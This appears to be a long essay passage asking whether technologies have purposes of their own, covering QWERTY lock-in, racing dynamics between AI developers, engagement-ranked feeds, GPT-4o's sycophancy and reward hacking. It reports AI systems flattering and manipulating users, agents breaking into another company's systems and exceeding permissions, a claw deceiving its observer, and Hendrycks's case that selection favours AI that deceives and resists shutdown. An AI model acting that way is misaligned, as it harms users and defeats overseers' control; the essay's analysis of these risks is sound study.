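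Kelly uses "want" to mean a tendency, not a conscious wish. He thinks the technium tends towards greater complexity and diversity, whatever inventors have in mind. Much of his evidence is about the timing of inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and about twenty people had made electric lamps of some kind before Thomas Edison. Different continents also developed technologies in a broadly similar order, with farming before cities and control of fire long before metalworking. Kelly infers that many inventions are nearly inevitable once the conditions for them are in place.

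He may be right about that, but we should expect simultaneous invention if inventors share the same ingredients. Suppose a device is impossible until someone discovers a better battery, and a thousand people then work on the device, each with a 1-in-500 chance of succeeding in any year. On average, two will succeed in the first year, and there is about a 59% chance that at least two will. Recurring sequences have a similar explanation, because some inventions depend on earlier ones, as smelting copper depends on a hot fire. These sequences also have exceptions. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals but apparently never built carts, probably because they had no oxen or horses to pull them.

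In a 2011 review of Kelly's book, the critic Evgeny Morozov objected that talk of what technology wants distracts attention from the companies and governments that shape it. The technium also doesn't fit either of the better-defined notions of purpose. Millikan's selected purposes require a lineage of copies competing with other variants, and there is only one technium, so its tendencies are more like clouds' tendency to rain than an ear's purpose of hearing. If Kelly instead means that individual technologies have interests as genes do, he needs another argument for his view that technology does people more good than harm, because a technology selected only for spreading could just as well make them miserable.

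His evidence is mostly about which things get invented. Telephones may have been inevitable because people everywhere want to talk to someone far away, in which case people's preferences explain their spread, just as they explain the poodle's coat.

### Winner and the car

The political theorist Langdon Winner had given a more sober account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He wanted to understand why people feel that technology is out of control, and he didn't attribute a will to it. Dotson (2015) credits him with the first analysis of the political implications of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

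Winner argues that a technology works only if people rearrange other things around it. A car needs roads, fuel stations, mechanics and traffic laws. He also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. A school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests may come to value whatever such tests can measure.

The car shows how both can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a family in a town with local shops and a good bus service buys a car for weekend trips. Once enough families do the same, the bus company loses passengers and cuts its routes, and the shops move to a retail park outside town. The next family buys a car because it can't get groceries without one. It chose the car, but on reflection it might prefer the old town, and perhaps the first family would too.

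That explains "bossy" cars better than Kelly does. Early farming was a similar trap, because each season's sensible decision made the next one harder to avoid. Winner thought the answer was political, since people who can't bring back the bus through their individual purchases might still vote for it. Voting would be an odd remedy if the obstacle were a purpose of the car's own.

### The QWERTY keyboard

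Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, called lock-in. A product is locked in if people keep choosing it because others chose it earlier, even though something better is now available. The standard example, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard.

Christopher Latham Sholes patented a typewriter in 1868 and tried various keyboards, partly to stop the mechanism from jamming. The manufacturer Remington began producing his machine commercially in late 1873. At a contest in Cincinnati in 1888, Frank McGurrin, who could type without looking at the keys, easily beat Louis Taub, who hunted for each letter on a rival machine with a different layout. McGurrin happened to use a Remington. David argued that typists then learned the layout most offices owned, while offices bought the layout most typists knew. He thought this drove the industry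 "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

A technology can persist even when everyone would be better off with another. Suppose a new keyboard layout would make everyone 10% faster, but a typist who learns it alone can't use the machines in other offices. She does better to stay with the old layout, and so does everyone else, although they would all gain by switching together. We could then correctly predict which layout people would use from how many copies of each already existed, but not from which one typists would like best.

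This happened with QWERTY only if a better layout lost to it. The usual candidate is the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. The main evidence in its favour is a 1944 US Navy trial, from which the Navy concluded that retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days after the course ended.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis spent a long time looking for the Navy's report, and finally found a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in a Vermont farmhouse. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) gives their account of it:

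| | Retrained on Dvorak | Given more training on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| Typists | 14 | 18 |
| Starting speed (words a minute) | 32 | 29 |
| Reported improvement | 75% | 28% |

These figures are less decisive than they look because the trial measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but it compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which counted some of their early progress as part of their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Without that averaging, the gain would be perhaps 15 words a minute instead of about 8, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group.

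That still leaves a gap, but the report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. It also mentions two earlier trials and dismisses them as not "truly fair tests". Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and apparently ran this one.

In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, asked Earle Strong to decide whether its typists should switch to Dvorak. *Dvorak keyboard layout*, an encyclopedia-style article, describes how he retrained one group on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then gave them further practice alongside a group of equally able typists who practised on QWERTY. Unlike in the earlier trial, the Dvorak group showed no advantage, and Strong advised the government to spend its money on QWERTY practice.

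Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, conclude that there is "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse them in turn of bending the facts by leaving out relevant information about Strong. The supporters say he had declared his opposition to new keyboards years before his trial and wouldn't let others see his data. He had only ten typists in each group, so he could also have missed a modest difference. The two trials therefore give little reason to believe that Dvorak has a large advantage, but they can't rule out a small one.

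Even if Dvorak were slightly faster, keeping QWERTY wouldn't be a mistake for people who already know it. With a 5% advantage, someone who types for two hours a day would save about six minutes a day, and would need about a thousand working days, or four years, to recover 100 hours of retraining. But if the Navy's figure of ten days were right, any large office that owned its typewriters could have retrained its staff and made a profit within weeks, whatever other offices did. So the larger Dvorak's claimed advantage is, the harder it is to explain by lock-in why nobody acted on it.

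Computers have since removed most of the difficulty of using a different layout on other people's machines, because anyone can change the layout in the settings. Very few people do. The remaining obstacle is mainly the typist's own habits, so her preferences explain her choice quite well once we count the trouble of relearning.

Even if David was right, QWERTY wouldn't need a purpose of its own. It could persist just because typists want to use the machines they will find at work, and employers want staff who can use the machines they own. The side of the road people drive on is a better example of a choice that is hard to change alone, because a lone driver who switches is likely to crash. In September 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right overnight. Nobody then had a reason to go back, since every driver wanted to be on the same side as the others.

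### Rivalry between states and firms

Getting everyone to switch together isn't enough when each person gains by breaking the agreement. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that much of the large-scale history of technology works like this. Societies can adopt whatever technologies suit their values, but a society that rejects a militarily or economically powerful one may lose a war or fall behind in trade. It then has to copy its rivals or give way to them. Dafoe calls this theory military–economic adaptationism.

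He presents it as a compromise between technological determinism and the opposing view that people shape technologies to suit themselves. Which view fits better depends partly on scale. A historian of one factory will find managers and workers arguing about how to use a machine, and either side may win. Over centuries and continents, factories and armies that made poor use of their machines tend to disappear from the record.

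Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. After a single government had unified the country and closed it to most foreigners, gun-making dwindled, though it didn't stop, and warriors went back to prizing the sword. This lasted more than two hundred years. Then, in 1853, the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Its warriors probably still preferred swords after 1853, but acting on that preference had become too dangerous.

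More systematic evidence also fits Dafoe's theory. Countries have tended to adopt new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when one state dominated, and changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the rate of adoption. However, most of these technologies, such as railways and telephones, were also things that people wanted.

Rivalry can produce an outcome that nobody likes. In an invented example, two firms are developing the same risky product. Each can be careful and test it thoroughly, or be fast and test it less. The first number in each cell is what Firm A gets and the second is what Firm B gets, counting everything they care about, including safety.

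| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up fast and get 2 each, though both would prefer that both be careful and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

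The firms collectively want a different result, so we would make the wrong forecast if we asked the two directors which outcome they endorse. But the numbers in the table are the firms' preferences. Anyone who knows them, and knows that each firm decides for itself, can predict the result without supposing that the product wanted both firms to hurry.

Unlike talk of a technology's purposes, the table also shows what would change the outcome. If a regulator's fine or a loss of customers took more than 1 from a fast firm's earnings, being careful would be the better choice whatever the other firm did. Expecting to meet again can also give firms a reason to be careful. Suppose each firm promises to be careful until the other is fast, and to be fast from then on. If *p* is the chance of another round after each one, staying careful earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*), while breaking the agreement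 earns 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Staying careful earns at least as much when *p* is at least one half. A firm that thinks the current round will decide everything has no such reason to keep its promise.

Dafoe's argument doesn't require anybody to calculate like this. A director who is careful on principle earns 1 while her rival earns 4, so the rival has four times as much to spend on the next product. After enough rounds, most surviving firms will be fast, including any that were fast for no good reason. The directors' preferences matter less here because profit determines which firms survive. The copying question becomes useful again, because "what habits would surviving firms have?" is easier to answer reliably than "what do directors want?" The answer still comes entirely from an account of profits and losses.

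### Hendrycks's argument about AI

The rival firms may be selling something that can itself act. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between developers will then produce selfish AI, even if no developer wants it:

1. AI systems differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold.
2. Companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI, with less checking, will beat those that don't.
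3. Systems with fewer scruples will usually perform better. One that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.
4. The most widespread systems will therefore tend to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that increases a system's own spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Boudry and Friederich accept the first step of his argument, which applies to domesticated animals such as spaniels as well as to AI. They disagree with him about who or what does the selecting.

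Hendrycks's main historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand and control. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and were more capable, but nobody could inspect their reasoning in the same way. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to prevent this.

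This is good evidence that developers will give up some safety for performance, as the two-firm example suggests. It is weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish systems, because a program can be opaque without doing anything to promote itself. Some of his other examples are closer to the poodle. He describes how web browsers evolved, with Chrome replacing Internet Explorer, but by his own account users got the browser they wanted, since they left Internet Explorer because it was slow and kept failing to display pages.

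One of his examples would pass the test if it came true. In it, two AI systems do the same job, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so entangled in a company's daily work that removing it would cause chaos. The second is more likely to survive, even if the managers would much prefer the first. Being hard to remove would then spread for the same reason that green stems spread in barnyard grass.

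### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe and regulators can ground aircraft. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. In terms of the two-firm example, passengers, courts and regulators had made it expensive to be the faster firm.

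Nuclear power is the other case. The estimated risk of reactor core damage has fallen over the decades, although some early critics expected companies to cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting the major accidents.

These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety, and Hendrycks doesn't claim that it does. They are weaker evidence about what will happen with AI. An air crash kills the airline's own customers in public, and investigators can usually find the cause. A reckless AI developer might do most of its harm to people who never bought its product. Nuclear power is also an odd example of market competition, since governments own or closely regulate most of the industry.

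Aviation has had safety lapses too. When Airbus brought out a more efficient aircraft, Boeing hurried to update its old 737 and promised airlines that pilots would need little retraining. Two of the updated planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, because of a control system that many pilots had never heard of, and 346 people died. Regulators had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. After the second crash they grounded the plane for well over a year, so the correction that Boudry and Friederich describe did happen, but too late to prevent either crash.

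Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences between AI and these older technologies. Regulators can list nearly every way a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for such a list. Its designers also don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich think neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage, because broad use will bring many kinds of testing and breeders managed without understanding genetics. They seem right about the breadth of uses, but the designers' limited understanding is more troubling, because a developer can reject only the faults it can detect.

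### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

If Hendrycks is right, we should expect developers to relax their safety rules when rivals get close, and to keep using systems that perform well even when those systems misbehave. If Boudry and Friederich are right, we should expect developers to reject systems that show signs of deceit or disobedience, since such products are bad for business and invite regulation.

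Several decisions fit Hendrycks's prediction. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it might loosen its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That July Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish, and produced one only the following month. Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A careful firm in the two-firm example would reason the same way, because being careful alone gives it the worst result in the table.

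Other decisions fit Boudry and Friederich's view. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections than before, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a clearer case of breeding against a trait, in which OpenAI gave up the planned release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its permissions.

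These decisions required sacrifices, and a developer that cared only about winning would have been unlikely to make them. But the training pause, like the grounding of Boeing's plane, followed a failure that everybody could see. It was also short, so it doesn't show what a developer would do if caution meant losing its lead for good.

Developers' own statements suggest that many of them think they are in a situation like the two-firm example. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should coordinate how fast it moves, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Such statements are easy to make, and a leading company might like a slowdown that preserved its advantage. If they are sincere, though, the speed of AI development differs from the one the people directing it would choose together, for reasons unrelated to any purpose of AI's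 own.

All this evidence is about companies, but Hendrycks's conclusion is about the traits of the systems they build. Companies can compete recklessly and still produce obedient AI, if obedient AI sells. To support his conclusion, someone would have to find a trait that makes systems spread even though both developers and users would prefer systems without it.

GPT-4o comes closest to the system Hendrycks describes, which nobody can switch off. OpenAI removed this older model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced a successor. Many users had grown attached to its warm manner and protested, and within days OpenAI gave it back to paying customers. The model came back because people missed it, roughly as Hendrycks predicted. But those people had asked for it back, so their preferences explain its return at least as well, if "preference" means what they chose and not necessarily what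 was good for them.

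## Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies also rely on what people choose, which they record constantly. Each click, reply or pause over a video helps determine what a person sees next, and people often describe the result by saying that "the algorithm wants your attention". Toscano (2022), in *But seriously*, asks what algorithms want, and answers with "collective intentionalities" that people share through the tools they use. This answer attributes the wanting to people and their practices, but doesn't specify which people. A feed involves a company, its advertisers and its users, who don't all want the same thing.

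### How a ranking system works

Twitter, renamed X in 2023, has about 42 million daily users. They write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes how software chooses which posts to show each user. The software removes clearly illegal posts, picks out candidates for the user, ranks them, and inserts advertisements between them.

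To rank the candidates, engineers train a program on records of what users have done. For each post, the program estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, linger on it for two minutes, and so on. In 2023, Twitter's program made ten such estimates for each post, multiplied each one by a weight that the engineers had chosen, and added up the results. A predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

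Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. An insult to the user's political party might have a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The feed ranks the insult first, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

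The ranking program also goes through selection, because companies test versions on random groups of users and tend to keep the ones that bring people back. On Millikan's definition, holding attention is a selected purpose of the program, since earlier versions survived by doing it. But the company also wanted the program to do this. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that most of these companies' revenue comes from advertising, so they need people to view or click on as many ads as possible. Anyone who knows this can predict that the program will be good at holding attention. So far, the sentence about the algorithm, like the one about the poodle's genes, adds nothing to what people's preferences already explain.

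Users, by contrast, don't choose the weights, though their behaviour trains the program. The question is whether ranked feeds have traits that users would reject.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

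Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however the feed is ordered. Comparing their ranked feed with the latest tweets from the accounts they follow shows what the ranking adds.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | Ranked feed compared with the latest tweets |
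|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

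People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall than the most recent ones, but the ranking did give them political tweets they didn't want. They said they preferred the most recent political tweets, even though the program had picked the ranked ones because it predicted that people would engage with them.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies check whether users come back, and that people probably come back to things that make them feel good. This prediction was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety.

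One might suspect that people gave respectable answers and secretly enjoyed the fights. To see what the answers implied, Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted. This imaginary feed was less angry than Twitter's. But it was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who only wanted to look high-minded would presumably have turned those down too. (The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers a single moment in the history of one site.)

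Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar split in late 2024. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the ranking promoted tended slightly to express opposing values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and it disappeared for Republicans when the researchers repeated the study.

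Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or shared fitted their values well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and people often reply to something because they object to it. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but if each reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. People who reply to posts they object to would then be shown more of them. Nobody has yet tested this explanation experimentally.

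It is less clear how much the companies gain from hostile posts. ProMarket describes a study in which people spent less time on the sites when a browser extension hid toxic posts. But Milli and colleagues cite another experiment in which moving hostile political posts further down the feed didn't reduce liking and sharing. Northwestern University (2026) reports a comparison of three feeds over two months and roughly 20 million posts. One feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Its users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much. So users' enjoyment doesn't explain the toxic posts, and advertising revenue may explain only some of them.

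### A user who can't stop scrolling

People can spend an hour on posts they would rather not have seen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mathematically. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side decides whether to visit the site.

- The considered side gets a value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a chance *q* that it is still interested.
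- The user could be doing something else, which is worth *W* for the time each item takes.
- After any item, there is a chance *p* that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next, whatever the considered side thinks. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness".

The average number of items in a visit is then 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*). The first term counts the items the user wanted, and the second counts the extra ones seen on impulse. The average benefit to the considered side is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*), because the extra items are worth nothing to it but still take up time.

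Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The user then wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items seen per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

In this model, visits get longer as the company makes its content more moreish, until they have doubled and the user gets no benefit from them. If the company goes any further, the user quits, so engagement is always highest at that point.

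The company could also reach twenty items by making its content interesting for longer. If *p* is 0 and *q* is 0.95, the user wants all twenty items and gains 20 from them. A company that only measures the length of visits can't tell this user from the one who gains nothing.

Moreishness isn't always bad. If the more moreish posts are also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, after which more engagement no longer brings more benefit. A model can't show how often real feeds pass that point, but the Twitter audit suggests that they do with politics.

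Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company cares only about its users' wellbeing. It still harms them because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. Neither the company's good intentions nor the user's considered preferences would predict a visit in which the user views twenty items and gets nothing of value. Counting the impulse to view them as a preference too would save the redundancy claim, but leave it with almost no content.

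### Feeds that change what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user's tastes as fixed. A feed might also change them, as if living with a poodle made people want fluffier dogs. Explaining the poodle by people's love of fluffy dogs would then be partly circular, since the poodle would have helped cause that love.

An invented example shows how changing a user's interests could increase clicks. A woman with broad interests clicks on half of what a feed shows her. If she became a devoted fan of one football club, she would click on 90% of posts about it. Turning her into a fan takes ten posts about the club, and she clicks on only 30% of those. A program trained to get the next click will avoid those ten posts, because she is more likely to click on something else. Over a hundred posts, though, her broad interests would produce 50 clicks, while making her a fan would produce 84,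 with 3 from the first ten posts and 81 from the other ninety. A program trained to maximize total clicks may therefore end up turning her into a fan.

A program that ranks a feed can learn to shift users' tastes without anyone asking it to. During training, it tries various sequences of posts, and the training process reinforces the ones that bring in more clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the same point about online shops, where a system might learn to shift customers' tastes to increase sales even though the people who installed it didn't intend this.

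*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users chose less randomly in some parts of the circle than in others. Predictable users are easier to please, so moving their tastes towards those parts raises engagement. One program learned to maximise immediate engagement and another learned to maximise long-run engagement.

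| | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Value of the same content, judged by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Value judged by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-run program moved users' tastes into one small region. It got more engagement, but the value of its content, judged by users' original tastes, was slightly negative. The short-sighted program moved tastes in the same direction but less strongly, so training a program on the next click doesn't make it harmless. When Carroll and colleagues added a penalty for moving users away from the tastes they started with or would otherwise have developed, the long-run program's engagement fell to 5.28, but the value of its content by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

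Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would be a successful strategy. It shows that a program trained this way can find such a strategy if one exists. It doesn't show whether changing real people's tastes would work as well, and Carroll and colleagues said that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice.

The best field evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used the site more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, but the switch had no detectable effect on which party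 they supported.

Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed little. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this was because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following on the chronological feed. This may help explain why experiments that switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers changed which videos a YouTube-style system recommended. This affected what people watched and for how long, but barely moved their political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a large field experiment that showed people less from sources on their own political side, and found that these sources were common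 but not polarizing. Neither experiment rules out slower changes over several years.

A ranked feed can therefore change what its users later choose, at least on X. But the experiment doesn't show that the ranking moved people to the right *because* this made them more engaged. The shift may have been a by-product, like the black noses of the fluffy puppies. To show that the effect Carroll and colleagues simulated happens in practice, researchers would have to find that people engaged more because their views had changed, and that training favoured the program for this reason.

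### Flattery from GPT-4o

Chatbots also learn from their users' reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. People soon noticed that the new version praised poor ideas and encouraged rash decisions. AI researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another one that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it.

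Users had approved of the flattery in one sense, but people can enjoy each agreeable answer without wanting an adviser who always agrees, and a thumbs-up on a single answer records only the enjoyment. OpenAI didn't want the flattery either, since it withdrew the update quickly and publicly. The flattery is easier to predict from the ratings than from what users or the company would have endorsed.

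Later research suggests that this wasn't limited to one update. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested eleven AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that chose models by how often people returned to them would therefore tend to choose flattering ones.

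In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This behaviour could not have been predicted from the average user's preferences.

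### Cigarettes

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think cases like these count against Boudry and Friederich. They argue that even if developers breed AI to be docile, the platforms that use it may then select for engagement or virality. Boudry replies that when an AI system is selected as engagement bait, somebody is breeding it for a trait they value, so it isn't evolving blindly. He blames the harm on people who want profits, as he does with cigarettes. He also cites sycophancy as a sign of how thoroughly companies have domesticated AI.

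The comparison with tobacco companies works well for a company that knows what its feed is doing and leaves it unchanged because it is profitable, but less well for one that didn't intend the effect. Tobacco companies wanted cigarettes to be addictive because addicts buy more. Twitter wanted replies, which is not the same as wanting anger. To predict an angry feed from that aim, someone would also have to know what people reply to.

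Facebook's history shows that what engages people can differ from what they prefer. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts which drew angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

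The company's wish for profit explains why it rewarded reactions in the first two years, but not why the feed favoured abusive posts, which apparently brought in no extra activity. The cigarette comparison fits better after 2019, because the company knew about the problem and took another year to fix it. The comparison fits GPT-4o's flattery poorly, because OpenAI reversed the update within days. It doesn't fit the company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which harms its users without trying to profit from them.

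Boudry could appeal to his view that unconscious selection is also domestication, which would cover Facebook's angry faces. But he would then have to give up the idea that the harm in such cases always comes from human intentions, since people can breed something harmful without meaning to.

He could keep the narrower claim that people controlled what got selected, and that control matters in practice. Facebook changed its feed by changing a number, and OpenAI removed the flattering version by restoring the old one, but farmers could not do the same with barnyard grass.

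Saying that the algorithm wants your attention doesn't help with such repairs. That description fits a program trained on the next click as well as one trained on a year of clicks, yet the two treated their users very differently in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. It also omits details an engineer would need to reduce the anger in the feed, such as the fact that a reply might count 27 times as much as a like.

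## Reward hacking in AI training

Developers also train AI systems to raise a number. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, and software or a person gives the attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the program to do more of what earned high scores and less of what earned low ones. The designers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but they look at very few of the millions of attempts.

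Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. In a well-known case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game earned points by steering in circles to collect items instead of finishing the race. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a robotic claw that hovered in front of a ball, so that the person watching thought it had grabbed the ball. (He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI.) Anyone who knew only what the designers wanted would have wrongly predicted that the boat would win races and the claw would grab the ball.

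Training roughly meets Lewontin's three conditions, with attempts at a task in place of animals. It usually adjusts one program instead of breeding many, so a behavior spreads by making up a growing share of that program's attempts. Developers have more control over training than any dog breeder has over dogs, since they can change the scoring rule or start again. If a trait they don't want can still spread, it will be a clearer exception to the redundancy claim than tall cereals were.

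### Proxies that are safe to pursue

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which is used in training. Two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies (rules for how to act in each situation) A and B such that A earns more than B by the proxy reward but less by the true reward. Moving from B to A would then look like progress in training while giving the designers less of what they want.

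The example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers are the values of cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes. The proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes. The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

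Leaving one room out of the proxy reward does no harm, but leaving out two does. Valuing all the rooms equally is also harmless, unless the kitchen matters slightly more than the others. It is hard to predict which simplifications are safe.

Even the first proxy can be hacked if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the bedroom and nothing else, which earns 1 by either measure. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. It earns only 0.9 by the proxy, which ignores the kitchen, but 1.9 by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a program can mix its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Language models are programs of this kind, because they normally choose each word with some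 probability.

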